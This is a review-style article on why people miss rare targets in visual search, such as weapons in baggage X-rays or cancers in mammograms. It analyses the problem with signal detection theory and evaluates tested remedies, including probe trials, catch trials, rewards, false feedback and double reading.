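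*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried this in their 2007 baggage experiments without success. In one experiment, volunteers looked for several kinds of target at once, with prevalences that included 1%, 5%, 10% and 34%. They missed a larger share of the rarer kinds, even though they were finding targets regularly.

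In *The impact of relative prevalence on dual-target search for threat items*, Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2010) had 18 volunteers search X-ray images, each showing 12 separate objects, for metal weapons (guns and knives) and homemade bombs. Half of the images contained one or the other. For six volunteers, metal weapons appeared in 45% of images and bombs in 5%. The rates were reversed for another six, and for the remaining six each kind appeared in 25%.

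Volunteers missed more metal weapons, and took longer to find them, when the weapons appeared in 5% of images rather than 45%. For bombs, neither difference was significant, although a measure combining speed and accuracy did show an effect. With six people in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference in the number of bombs missed.

Unfamiliarity is an unlikely explanation. In every session, the same volunteers also searched for each kind of target separately, with a target in half of the images. These separate searches included 80 metal weapons and 80 bombs per session, so the volunteers had plenty of practice with whichever kind was rare in the mixed search. They also took longer to declare an image empty in the mixed search than when they were looking for only one kind, which suggests that they had not stopped looking for the rare kind.

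The mixed search was also harder, with sensitivity (d′) averaging 1.8, compared with 2.4 for metal weapons alone and 2.2 for bombs alone. A searcher looking for both common and rare targets may therefore do worse than one looking for only one kind. This added difficulty does not explain the effect of prevalence on metal weapons, since all three groups were looking for two kinds.

Godwin and colleagues suggest that people use a separate criterion for each kind of target and set a stricter one for the rarer kind. The usual formulas cannot test this because they would need a separate false-alarm rate for each kind. When a volunteer presses "present" for an image that holds only harmless objects, the researcher doesn't know whether the volunteer thought they saw a knife or a bomb. The overall criterion (c) did not differ significantly between the groups. This could be because volunteers became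 stricter about one kind and more lenient about the other, or because they simply became worse at noticing the rare kind.

### Why a rare knife is easier to find than a rare gas can

Rarity reduces detection more for some kinds of target than for others. In *The influence of category representativeness on the low prevalence effect*, O'Donnell and Wyble (2022) first asked 44 students to list things that passengers cannot take into an aeroplane cabin. Twenty-three named knives, twelve named water bottles, two named fireworks, and none named gas cans.

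Other students then searched 400 displays of four pictures each for prohibited items, with two seconds to answer for each display. About 50 students looked for knives and gas cans, and about 50 others looked for water bottles and fireworks. Half of the displays contained a prohibited item. For each student, one kind of item appeared in 45% of displays and the other in 5%, and the experimenters varied which kind was rare.

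| Item | Found when common | Found when rare | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives | 94.7% | 83.8% | 11 |
| Gas cans | 87.8% | 44.8% | 43 |
| Water bottles | 90.6% | 70.8% | 20 |
| Fireworks | 91.9% | 59.6% | 32 |

Visibility cannot account for the drops, because the students searched for the same kinds of object at both frequencies. Students found water bottles and fireworks about equally often when they were common, but rarity reduced detection of fireworks more than detection of water bottles.

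O'Donnell and Wyble propose that finding a target makes people more ready to notice that kind again, while their readiness for kinds they have not seen slowly fades. They also propose that finding any prohibited item reminds people of the whole category, especially its most typical members. Students who keep finding gas cans would therefore stay fairly alert to knives, but finding knives would do little to remind them of gas cans. The experimenters did not measure this readiness directly. Students had seen example pictures of the possible targets beforehand, but some may have forgotten that gas cans counted, so poor memory for the instructions could explain part of the largest drop.

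The results also make the Airport Scanner figures harder to interpret. If the rarest items in the game were also ones that people seldom think of as forbidden, rarity alone would not explain how often players missed them. Players might also find a rare gun much more often than the 27% average for rare items.

### Attention favours the common kind

Medical Xpress reports that Mitroff attributes the game results to players learning how often each item appeared and giving the rare ones low priority. Experiments on guidance support this idea.

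In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, Chan and Chan also had people watch the colour-changing discs for two target colours at once, and people missed the rarer colour more often. Extra discs hindered the search for the common colour less, which showed that people searched for it more efficiently.

When Chan and Chan instead varied how common targets were overall, efficiency did not change, although people still missed a larger share of targets when they were rare. Lower overall prevalence therefore seems to leave guidance mostly unchanged, perhaps because people still have only one thing to look for. But when a common kind of target competes with a rare one, guidance shifts towards the common kind. In eye-tracking studies that Chan and Chan cite, people looked at the more common target sooner, at least when the two kinds looked different.

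When guidance towards a rare kind of target is weaker, a search of normal length can end before the searcher reaches it. Imagine that a screener examines 12 of the 20 objects in a bag before moving on. If guidance always brings common weapons into the first 12, the screener will examine every one of them. If a rare weapon attracts no more attention than a hairbrush, the screener will examine it only 60% of the time and miss it the other 40%, even without stopping earlier than usual or becoming stricter about what counts as a weapon. This may help explain why extra practice targets help people find rare targets with similar features, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found.

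## Whether missing rare targets is a rational response to base rates

It may be partly sensible to require stronger evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. A faint shadow on a mammogram is less likely to be cancer if one woman in 300 has the disease than if one in two does. A radiologist who treated the shadow the same way in both cases would be ignoring useful information. Signal detection theory gives a way to calculate how much evidence a searcher should require, given the prevalence and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

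### The best criterion

Suppose a baggage screener has looked at a bag and has an amount of evidence, x, that it holds a weapon. Weapons are present in a share p of all bags. The likelihood ratio, L(x), is how many times more probable this evidence would be if the bag held a weapon than if it did not. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the bag holds a weapon are:

odds = [p / (1 − p)] × L(x)

If correct answers cost nothing, the screener does best on average by stopping the bag whenever these odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, are greater than the cost of a false alarm. That is the same as answering "target" whenever L(x) exceeds β, where

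β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

When the two bell curves have the same width and x starts from the point halfway between their averages, L(x) equals e^(d′x). Taking logarithms gives the best criterion:

c = ln β / d′

Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give a more general version for tasks that reward correct answers. Their version replaces each cost with the difference between the payoffs for the right and the wrong answer.

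If a screener with a d′ of 2 checks 10,000 bags and 100 of them hold a weapon, the best criterion depends heavily on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

| Cost of a miss | β | Best c | Weapons missed (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 99 | 2.3 | 90 | 5 |
| 10 times a false alarm | 9.9 | 1.1 | 56 | 160 |
| 99 times a false alarm | 1 | 0 | 16 | 1,570 |
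| 1,000 times a false alarm | 0.1 | −1.2 | 2 | 5,560 |

The screener in the top row makes 95 errors, the fewest possible with that d′, and misses 90% of the weapons. Someone who cleared every bag without looking would make 100 errors, so searching prevents only five. In the third row, the heavier weight on a miss exactly offsets the 99-to-1 odds against a weapon, so the best criterion is neutral.

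Clearer evidence also reduces misses. With a d′ of 4 and equal costs, the best criterion is 1.1 and the screener misses about 20% of the weapons, because strong evidence can outweigh a low base rate.

### How far searchers actually move

When prevalence changes, real searchers usually shift their criterion too little to minimise errors. The table compares their actual shift with the optimal one calculated from the formula. *Reward delays quitting in visual search* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports the last experiment, in which 33 students looked for a vertical bar among tilted ones.

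| Experiment | Change in prevalence | Actual shift in c | Best shift with equal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleck and Mitroff, no correction key | 50% to 2% | 0.78 | 1.04 |
| Miyazaki, students unobserved | 50% to 2% | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Kosovicheva and colleagues, full feedback | 50% to 4% | 0.75 | 1.28 |
| Kang and colleagues | 80% to 20% | 0.47 | 0.80 |

People can shift their criterion too little when targets become rare and still miss more targets than they would if they were minimising errors. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers were already strict at 50% prevalence, with a c of 0.6 when the best value was 0. At 2% prevalence they missed 31% of the tools, whereas a searcher with the same d′ who made as few errors as possible would have missed about 20%. Minimising errors therefore can't fully explain their misses. They may have overlooked some tools regardless of their criterion, which would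 raise c at every level of prevalence.

Radiologists differ from the error-minimising ideal in the other direction, missing fewer cancers than it predicts. In the experiment by Evans and colleagues with hidden mammograms, they missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, but would have missed practically all of them if they had only been trying to minimise errors at 1% prevalence. By the formula, their answers in the clinic would be best if they considered a miss about 80 times as bad as a false alarm, or about 270 times as bad if they expected the usual prevalence of 0.3%. Their answers in the laboratory, where half of the cases showed cancer, imply that they considered a miss less than twice as bad.

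Radiologists may well care more about misses when they believe the patients are real. But the results would be the same if they cared equally in the laboratory and the clinic and adjusted too little to the change in prevalence. In that case, under-adjustment protects patients, because radiologists who fully adjusted their laboratory criterion would miss nearly every cancer in the clinic.

Researchers call the tendency to stay too close to the neutral point "conservatism". The word is confusing because a searcher who shows conservatism when targets are rare has a less conservative criterion than the ideal.

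Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, measured it in a large online experiment. Volunteers saw two squares for 0.3 seconds and decided which contained more dots. On some trials, a message told them that one side was three times as likely to be correct. On others, a message told them that a correct choice of one side would earn three points instead of one. According to the formula, both messages should shift the criterion equally. The table gives the median results when the message favoured the left side.

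| Message | Actual c | Best c |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as likely, shown before the dots | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Three times as likely, shown after the dots | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Three times the reward, shown before the dots | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Three times the reward, shown after the dots | 0.30 | 0.73 |

People responded much less to rewards than to probabilities. It is less certain that they adjusted too little to probabilities, because the favoured side was actually correct on only 66% of trials, about twice as often as the other. For those odds, the best values in the top two rows would be about 0.46 and 0.57, and volunteers went beyond both. But they received no feedback, so they had little chance to discover that the message exaggerated the odds.

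Locke and Robinson found a similar response to rewards when they reanalysed an experiment in which recognising a high tone earned four times as much as recognising a low one. The best criterion was −0.4, but the average was −0.13 among healthy volunteers and 0.05 among people with anxiety or low mood.

### Why people adjust too little

One possible reason people set suboptimal criteria is that they weight money and probabilities subjectively. Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, measured each volunteer's weights by having them choose between lotteries. The volunteers also reported which of two places a faint pattern had appeared in, with unequal probabilities and rewards. Their criteria were not close to optimal, even by their own weights. A better predictor was how steeply a volunteer's subjective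 gain rose as the criterion moved away from neutral, which suggests that people shift their criterion further when they see more to gain.

The gain from shifting the criterion can become very small near the best value. In the example with 10,000 bags and equal costs, moving the criterion c from 0 to 1 prevents about 1,300 errors, while moving it from 2 to 2.3 prevents only two or three. A screener adjusting by trial and error would hardly notice the second improvement.

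Another explanation is probability matching, in which people give each answer about as often as it is correct. The screener with a d′ of 2 would then stop 1% of bags, with a c of about 1.5, and miss 68% of targets. *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* compares a task in which people chose between two categories with one in which they set the cut-off. Participants were more conservative when choosing between categories. If they had simply misjudged how common each category was, they should have been equally conservative in both tasks, so the paper proposes that a poor decision rule such as matching may be responsible.

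People also find it hard to disregard weak evidence. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* reports memory tests in which people had little or nothing to remember but faced serious consequences for one kind of error. They could have avoided that error by nearly always giving the safe answer. Yet they made it at least 25% of the time on average, even with feedback that admonished them each time. In visual search, a similar difficulty could lead a screener to clear bags that look harmless even when told to stop any bag that raises doubt.

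### Time as a cost

The formula for c assumes that the searcher has already gathered the evidence. Searchers also have to decide how long to look, and every second spent on one bag delays the next. This gives them another possible reason to miss rare targets.

Imagine a screener who recognises every weapon they examine and starts with the most suspicious objects. If the bag holds a weapon they haven't yet found, the next object they examine has a 30% chance of being it. The screener values finding a weapon as much as the time it takes to examine 1,000 objects, so they keep searching while the next object has more than a one-in-1,000 chance of being a weapon.

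| Prevalence | Value of finding a weapon | Objects to examine | Weapons missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 objects' time | 16 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1,000 objects' time | 4 | 24% |
| 1% | 99,000 objects' time | 16 | 0.3% |

Here a lower quitting threshold is the best response to rarity unless finding a weapon becomes more valuable. But stopping partway makes sense only with guidance, meaning that the screener looks in the likelier places first. If the screener examined 20 objects in random order at 1% prevalence, each object, from first to last, would have about a 0.05% chance of being the weapon, so it would be worth checking either all of them or none.

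Biologists have studied a similar decision in animals looking for food. *The marginal value theorem (usually) tells you when it is time* (Wolfe) illustrates it with berry picking. A picker should leave a patch when the rate of finding berries there drops below the average rate for the whole field, including time spent walking. In laboratory versions of the task, people stay longer in each patch when patches are further apart, as the theorem predicts. *When is it time to move to the next map?* (Ehinger and Wolfe, 2016) applies the idea to images that contain an unknown number of targets. A searcher should move on when the expected value of staying falls below that of leaving, and both depend on the searcher's beliefs about how many targets there are and where they might be.

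This theory does not by itself justify giving up sooner when targets are rare everywhere. If a screener gained only from finding weapons, rarity would reduce the value of staying with the current bag, but it would reduce the value of moving to the next one almost as much. Quitting sooner makes sense when finishing has its own value, as when a volunteer with a fixed number of trials wants to go home or a screener has a queue of passengers waiting.

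How well people follow the theory is also uncertain. *FoMo*, a 2026 paper on visual foraging, cites a recent review that found the marginal value theorem a poor account of human behaviour. Dewis and colleagues had volunteers search for targets by turning virtual cubes. The volunteers searched just as thoroughly when targets were rare, so saving time can't explain their misses.

### Paying people to find rare targets

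If searchers weigh costs and benefits, a larger reward for finding a target should make up for its rarity. Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, varied both the frequency of a target in a cluttered scene and the payoffs. People detected a smaller share of targets when targets were rare, but larger rewards for detection restored their performance. The researchers accurately predicted detection in every condition with a model of a searcher who maximises expected reward. They concluded that employers could set payments to achieve any detection rate they wanted for rare targets.

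Kang and colleagues add important qualifications. The scenes in the 2009 study lasted only 50 milliseconds, so volunteers never had to decide when to stop searching. Rewards had no stable effect on detection in the study's first experiment, but they improved it in the second, when volunteers competed for the highest payout. Navalpakkam and colleagues argued that the results differed because people's sense of gains and losses is not proportional to the money. That is plausible, but it means an employer could not calculate the right bonus from the monetary costs alone.

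A model that fits people's choices also does not prove that people calculate the best choice. Clarke and colleagues describe two models of eye movements during search. In one, a simulated searcher always looks where it would gain the most information, and in the other, it picks movements at random from those that people typically make. Both models find a target in about as many glances as people do.

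In their own experiment, Kang and colleagues showed each picture for up to three seconds. The student could tell from the picture's colour whether a fast, correct answer would earn ten points, worth about one US cent.

| Prevalence | Misses, no reward | Misses, reward | Time to say "no", no reward | Time to say "no", reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.7% | 16.0% | 0.96 s | 1.00 s |
| 50% | 11.1% | 8.8% | 1.08 s | 1.10 s |
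| 80% | 5.5% | 3.5% | 1.20 s | 1.21 s |

Rewards reduced misses, most of all at 20% prevalence, but the students still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones. Their average criterion became less strict, falling from 0.38 to 0.26, and their d′ rose from 3.39 to 3.59.

The reward improved performance, but the change in criterion does not look like an attempt to maximise earnings. A correct "no" earned the same ten points as a correct "yes", so the payoffs gave students no reason to favour either answer. Only fast answers earned points, yet students took longer to say "no" when a reward was available. Kang and colleagues suggest that rewards strengthen the goal of finding something and make people more reluctant to give up.

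Other results are mixed. In the experiments by Hadjipanayi and colleagues, extra points for rare targets reduced the effect but did not remove it. Volunteers had to answer within one second to earn anything, which limited how much longer they could look. The paper also notes that two other teams failed to confirm that rewards restore the detection of rare targets. But it describes another experiment in which people collected many targets from each display without a time limit, and they preferred the most valuable kind even when it was rare.

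Rewards can also affect how people learn a task. In *The Role of Incentive Framing on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Lacson and colleagues, 2011), volunteers searching luggage gained or lost points for their answers, and these incentives helped them learn to search during training. A reward that improves skill can reduce misses without making searchers more inclined to stop harmless bags.

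### Best for the searcher or best for everyone else

The criterion that is best for the searcher can harm the public. A screener who stops a harmless bag must deal with the delay immediately, while one who clears a weapon usually never finds out. If these experiences make the two errors feel equally bad, the best criterion for the screener may let most weapons through. Passengers would choose a very different criterion. The screener's reasoning could be sound, and the fault would lie in the consequences the screener faces for each answer.

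Searchers might compensate for a target's rarity if finding something rare were more satisfying in itself. In *The effect of target scarcity on visual foraging*, Hughes, Statham and Clarke (2024) tested whether people favour scarce targets that are assigned no extra value, and found no evidence that they do.

Changing the consequences may not be enough, however, if people respond to them less than to probabilities. In the experiment with dots, when the messages came before the dots, volunteers moved about three quarters of the recommended distance for unequal probabilities but only about a quarter for unequal rewards. Suppose a screener with a d′ of 2 did the same at 1% prevalence, where a miss was 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The best c would be 0, but the screener would end up at about 1.1 and miss 55% of the weapons instead of 16%. Extending results from ratios of three to one this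 far is speculative, and the radiologists in the clinic did much better. But the example shows that a searcher can adjust too little to the rarity of targets and still miss too many of them.

Some misses are hard to explain as optimal choices. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers reversed many of their misses when they were given a key to do so, which means they had not intended those answers. A searcher whose mind has wandered has not weighed the evidence and decided to say "no" either. Optimal choice also does not easily explain why people who watched road clips without feedback hardly changed their criterion, even though they knew hazards would be rare.

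Someone defending the rational account could reply that habits and lapses result from a sensible policy. Pressing "no" automatically saves effort on hundreds of harmless pictures, and constant concentration is tiring, so a searcher might reasonably accept a few slips. But almost any error could be excused this way unless the theory also predicts when the error should disappear. If people are accepting more errors to save effort, slips and lapses should become less common as the stakes rise. The payoff experiments do not test this prediction well, because they didn't separate slips and lapses from other misses.

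## Remedies that have been tested

A remedy has to address the cause of the misses. Correction keys and forced delays mainly prevent hasty key presses, and rewards for finding rare targets have had mixed results. Researchers have also tried to change how often people expect a target, how much they care about missing one, what question they answer and how thoroughly they search. Several of these remedies do little, and others reduce misses but increase false alarms.

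### Bursts of common targets

People learn from experience that targets are rare, so extra targets should change what they expect. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried this in one of their 2007 baggage experiments. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe the design. After 300 practice bags, volunteers searched 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence without feedback. Ten bursts of 40 extra bags interrupted the search. Half of the bags in each burst held a weapon, and volunteers learned after each one whether they were right. (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes one burst in the middle, not ten.)

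The volunteers missed no larger a share of weapons at 2% prevalence than during the bursts. But they also raised more false alarms, and their d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had only relaxed their criterion for reporting a weapon. Chen and Howe add that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials, so an employer would have to keep repeating it. Ten bursts of 40 bags each would add 40% to the number of bags searched.

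The extra targets also need to resemble the rare one. In other experiments from the same series, volunteers looking for any kind of tool found a rare tool more often when another tool was common. A water bottle that appeared on 44% of trials did not help volunteers find a gun that appeared on 1%.

### Probe trials

In January 2026, Becker and colleagues published four experiments that tested single probe trials scattered through the search. The first compared scattered probes with probes grouped in a burst. In it, 102 students looked for a T among Ls at 10% prevalence, with and without 50 extra pictures that gave feedback. Some students saw the extra pictures in a burst halfway through, and half of those pictures contained a T. The others saw them at random points, and all 50 contained a T.

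Both methods increased detection on the ordinary pictures by similar amounts. This comparison may understate the burst's effect, because half of the pictures came before it. False alarms did not change, and "no" answers took about 0.2 seconds longer.

The second experiment tested whether probes for one target help people find another. In it, 160 students looked for a T or an O, each present in 10% of the ordinary pictures. The 50 probes were split between the two targets in different proportions. The table also shows how common each target was with the probes included. The gain is the average rise in the hit rate divided by the spread of that rise across students.

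| Share of probes showing the target | Target's prevalence, counting probes | Gain in detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | −0.16 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

The students did not get better at finding the target that never appeared in a probe. They found it slightly less often, but the drop was not significant. Adding probes for the other target had made this one rarer, because it now appeared in 15 of 200 pictures instead of 15 of 150. The students took longer to say "no" when there were probes, but the extra time did not help them find this target.

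Eye tracking in the third experiment suggests why. In it, 32 students searched 24 shapes, and one of the two targets appeared in four fifths of the probes. Misses fell from 32% to 24%. The students looked first at shapes that resembled the frequently probed target, a preference that lasted for about the first 12 fixations. They did not search more of the picture, looking at about 17 shapes before a correct "no" with or without probes. The share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, which accounts for about 70% of the improvement. The rate at which they looked at a target but failed to report it did not change significantly.

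Probes therefore seem to work mainly by improving guidance, although a higher quitting threshold may also have helped in the other three experiments, where "no" answers became slower.

In the fourth experiment, some students received no feedback on the probes, so they could not distinguish them from ordinary pictures. Misses of the frequently probed target fell from 29.5% to 21.1% across both groups, and feedback did not significantly change the size of the benefit. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making a target seem more common. They still recommend feedback, partly because students who received it were more accurate overall. This is weak support, because those students' advantage was not significantly larger in the block with probes than in the block without them, so they may have been better searchers to begin with.

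False alarms were below 2% in nearly every condition, so the researchers could not calculate d′ and c reliably. If a more lenient criterion alone had raised overall hits in the fourth experiment from 68.7% to 74.4%, false alarms would, by the usual formulas, have risen only from 1% to about 1.5%, or less than one extra false alarm per student. The eye movements are better evidence that the students searched more effectively.

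Screening programs might also need many probes. A clinic with three cancers per 1,000 mammograms would have to add about 108 mammograms with cancer to every 1,000 to raise the prevalence to 10%, the "low" level in these experiments.

### Fictitious weapons at airports

Airports already use a similar method called threat image projection, which superimposes a stored picture of a weapon or bomb on the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately identifies the threat as fictitious. Employers use the results to monitor individual screeners, and those who fall below a set standard for the month receive more training.

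Threat image projection was designed for training and assessment, but it also makes threats more common on screen. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* points out that it gives screeners frequent feedback, which they would otherwise lack because real threats are rare. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. However, the airports may have differed in other ways, and screeners may learn to recognise the stored pictures. Outsiders cannot easily check how well the system works because the performance data are classified.

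The probe experiments suggest that if most of the pictures of fictitious threats show guns, screeners may get better at finding guns but not explosives. Becker and colleagues doubt that an airport could insert enough probes to cover every form a threat might take. They think a varied set might still help if it reminded screeners of weapons in general, but their experiments used letters and did not test this.

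People who watch continuously also detect threats more reliably when threats are more frequent. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes a simulation of video surveillance with several cameras. People who encountered two threats in two hours failed to detect them correctly about 45% of the time. With more frequent threats, the error rate fell to 25%.

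### Catch trials in place of a second reader

Chen and Howe wanted to know whether breast screening could include catch trials, which are extra images that always contain a target (here a cancer), without increasing the workload. At the screening service in Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe proposed using one reader per mammogram and filling the time saved with catch trials.

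The researchers simulated both systems in two experiments, each with 34 people, mostly students. Real targets appeared in 4% of the real pictures, and adding about 71 catch trials for every 100 real pictures raised the prevalence to 44%. The researchers told the readers about the catch trials, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists, and gave feedback only on those trials. Other volunteers reviewed the suspicious findings, as a third radiologist would.

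The target was a faint T on a noisy background in one experiment and a blurred disc that looked more like a tumour in the other. The table shows the odds, estimated by resampling the data, that the system with catch trials had the higher value.

| Measure | Letters | Blurred discs |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| False-alarm rate | 6 to 1 | over 1,000 to 1 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.2 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 |

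Catch trials probably helped people find more targets in both experiments. But with the discs, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

Catch trials may still be useful, because the researchers compared them with double reading, which may itself reduce misses, and not with one reader working alone. The two systems also used different rules for combining opinions, which may explain some of the difference in false alarms. Each experiment had only seven pairs of readers, too few to rule out a modest change in sensitivity.

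### Telling people that they miss too many

Another way to relax a searcher's criterion is to report misses that never happened. In a 2012 letter-search experiment, Schwark and colleagues told volunteers after 20% of the pictures without a target that they had missed one. Volunteers then missed fewer real targets but raised more false alarms. They were also earning and losing points for their answers, which may have influenced the results too.

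*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports five experiments from 2025 by Melina Kunar and two colleagues. The first two tested false feedback without points. Untrained volunteers searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a tumour added by the researchers. After each block, some volunteers read that most people miss 20% of cancers but they were missing about 40%. They then missed far fewer cancers than volunteers who received no feedback, but they also raised more false alarms and took longer to say "no". d′ did not change significantly. Volunteers who read that they were doing better than average performed no differently from those who received no feedback.

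Kunar's team then tried to prevent the extra false alarms by telling volunteers that they were making too many misses and too many false alarms. False alarms still increased, and the fall in misses was no longer statistically significant. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate fall.

The false reports seem to have worked by making people more cautious rather than more motivated. In the first experiment, volunteers who were told they were doing badly missed the fewest cancers, but rated their own effort and motivation lower than the others did. An employer could not use false reports for long, because staff would eventually find out that the figures were invented.

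### Reminding people why it matters

The other three experiments tested honest appeals. Half of the 40 volunteers read that finding rare targets matters in cancer and security screening, and signed a pledge to do their best, before searching for a T among Ls at 4% prevalence. They missed fewer targets than the other half (p = 0.017) and had a higher d′. The other half received neither the explanation nor the pledge, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

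The pledge had no detectable effect when another 40 volunteers searched mammograms. The researchers suggest that people looking for cancer already have a reason to try hard. A stronger appeal helped in the last experiment. One group read a neutral description of breast screening, and the other read that mistakes could delay treatment and that their work might help save lives. The second group missed fewer cancers, with no detectable rise in false alarms, and searched for longer when no cancer was present.

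Radiologists already know all this, so the appeal may do less for them. All five experiments also used only rare targets. They show that an appeal can reduce misses in such searches, but it might reduce them just as much when targets are common.

Miyazaki expected that filming volunteers would make them more afraid of mistakes and keep them from needing more evidence to report a target when targets were rare. Volunteers found more targets overall when filmed, but the gap in detection between rare and common targets did not shrink.

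### Asking which item looks most like a target

In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item most similar to the target in every picture, whether or not a target was there, a strategy they called similarity search. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, people showed a strong low-prevalence effect under ordinary instructions and no detectable effect with similarity search.

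Similarity search removes two of the decisions that rarity affects. The searcher never has to decide when to give up and answer "no target" or whether an item is suspicious enough to report. But the searcher picks an item from every bag, including the harmless ones, so the choice doesn't show whether a bag should be opened.

Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore added a yes-or-no decision in *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*. Volunteers clicked on the most T-like shape and then said whether it was a true T. When true Ts were rare, volunteers were less likely to recognise one as a T, even after clicking on it. The same thing happened with road videos. People located hazards equally well whether the hazards were rare or common, but they more often said they would not need to respond when hazards were rare.

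These results suggest that similarity search mainly helps people find the target and does not change how strictly they decide whether an object is a target. Giving that decision to someone else would not solve the problem. If 10 of 1,000 bags hold a weapon and a screener marks one object in each bag, at most 10 of the 1,000 objects a colleague then judges are weapons, so prevalence is still no higher than 1%.

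### Making people look everywhere

Splitting a display into two halves did not reduce volunteers' errors in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence* (Kunar, Rich and Wolfe, 2010). Splitting should help if people miss rare targets because they leave part of a picture unsearched, since it directs them to the rest. The researchers showed volunteers half of the letters before adding the other half. The halves were the left and right sides in one experiment and were intermingled in two others. Volunteers still missed more targets at 2% prevalence than at 50%. Giving them a chance to correct their answers helped, but did not remove the effect.

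*Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* (2025) reports better accuracy when people see the segments of an image in quick succession. It cites estimates that 24% to 36% of missed cancers in mammography are in areas the radiologist did not search. Showing every segment could prevent such misses, but it might not remove the low-prevalence effect, since Hout and colleagues found that people miss rare targets even in rapid sequences.

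Eye trackers can show searchers which areas they have not yet covered. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, marked the areas that people had already inspected. Neither this system nor a similar one in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* made people search more thoroughly or reduced the low-prevalence effect. Such feedback also could not help people who look straight at a target without recognising it. The second paper suggests combining eye tracking with knowledge of where targets are likely to be, so that a searcher looking for a roadside bomb would not have to check the middle of a pond.

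### Two searchers

A second reader can catch what the first one misses, unless both miss the same things. Suppose two screeners each miss 31% of weapons and raise false alarms on 7% of harmless bags, and a bag is stopped if either finds it suspicious. If their errors are unrelated, together they miss about 10% of weapons and stop about 14% of harmless bags. If one of these screeners (with a d′ of 2) worked alone and became lenient enough to stop 14% of harmless bags, that screener would still miss about 18% of weapons. But if both screeners always miss the same weapons, together they still miss 31%.

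In the 2007 baggage experiments, pairs of searchers did little better than their stronger member alone. According to Chen and Howe, when one missed a weapon, the other tended to miss it too. In a later experiment with simulated mammogram reading, having two readers substantially reduced misses. Readers who shared a room became better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, while those in separate rooms became more willing to report a cancer. Becker and colleagues count the 2007 result as evidence that pairs do not reduce the low-prevalence effect, while Kunar's 2025 paper cites it as evidence that they do.

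The benefit may also depend on how hard each person tries. Social loafing is the tendency to make less effort in a team. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, examined this risk by comparing people who inspected images alone with pairs who inspected them one after the other. The second inspector could see the first one's marks in only one of the two experiments. Cymek measured how long people searched, how much of each image they covered, and what they found. These measures could show whether having a second inspector makes the first one careless.

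Double reading is also expensive. A programme with 100,000 mammograms needs 200,000 readings, plus a third opinion on disagreements.

### Choosing better searchers

An employer could also look for people who already do well when targets are rare. For *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 students took an hour-long set of tests. Five measures together accounted for about 52% of the variation in their scores at 10% prevalence: performance at 50% prevalence, visual working memory, sustained attention, speed of shifting attention, and introversion. None of the measures that predicted better detection was associated with significantly more false alarms, and two were associated with fewer.

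Most of the predictive power came from the search at 50% prevalence, which alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Such a test is convenient for employers because it needs 54 pictures instead of thousands.

If scores follow a bell curve and the tests predict as well for new applicants as for these students, an employer who hired only the best-scoring fifth would expect them to miss about 38% of the targets, compared with 60% for the whole group. The true benefit would probably be smaller, because the researchers chose the five measures using the same students' results. They also note that training might reduce the differences between people.

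*XRIndex* describes a short test for selecting X-ray screeners, for example when many must be recruited for a major event. Test scores are related to d′ in a baggage search at 50% prevalence, so the test may not identify people whose criterion stays steady when weapons become rare.

### The price in false alarms

Probes, the pledge and the stronger appeal reduced misses without a detectable rise in false alarms, and selection may do the same. Most of this evidence comes from searches for letters, in which people hardly ever raise false alarms. When Kunar's team tested the pledge on mammograms, it no longer reduced misses. Only the stronger appeal worked with medical images, in an experiment with only 40 untrained people. Bursts, catch trials and false reports of misses increased false alarms when the targets were harder to distinguish.

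A screening programme may still decide that finding more cancers is worth more false alarms. In the experiment with hidden mammograms, radiologists' miss rate was 18 percentage points lower in the laboratory than in the clinic, and their false alarm rate was 7 points higher. If a remedy produced the same change in the clinic, then among 10,000 women, 35 of whom have cancer, radiologists would find about six more cancers and recall about 700 more healthy women.

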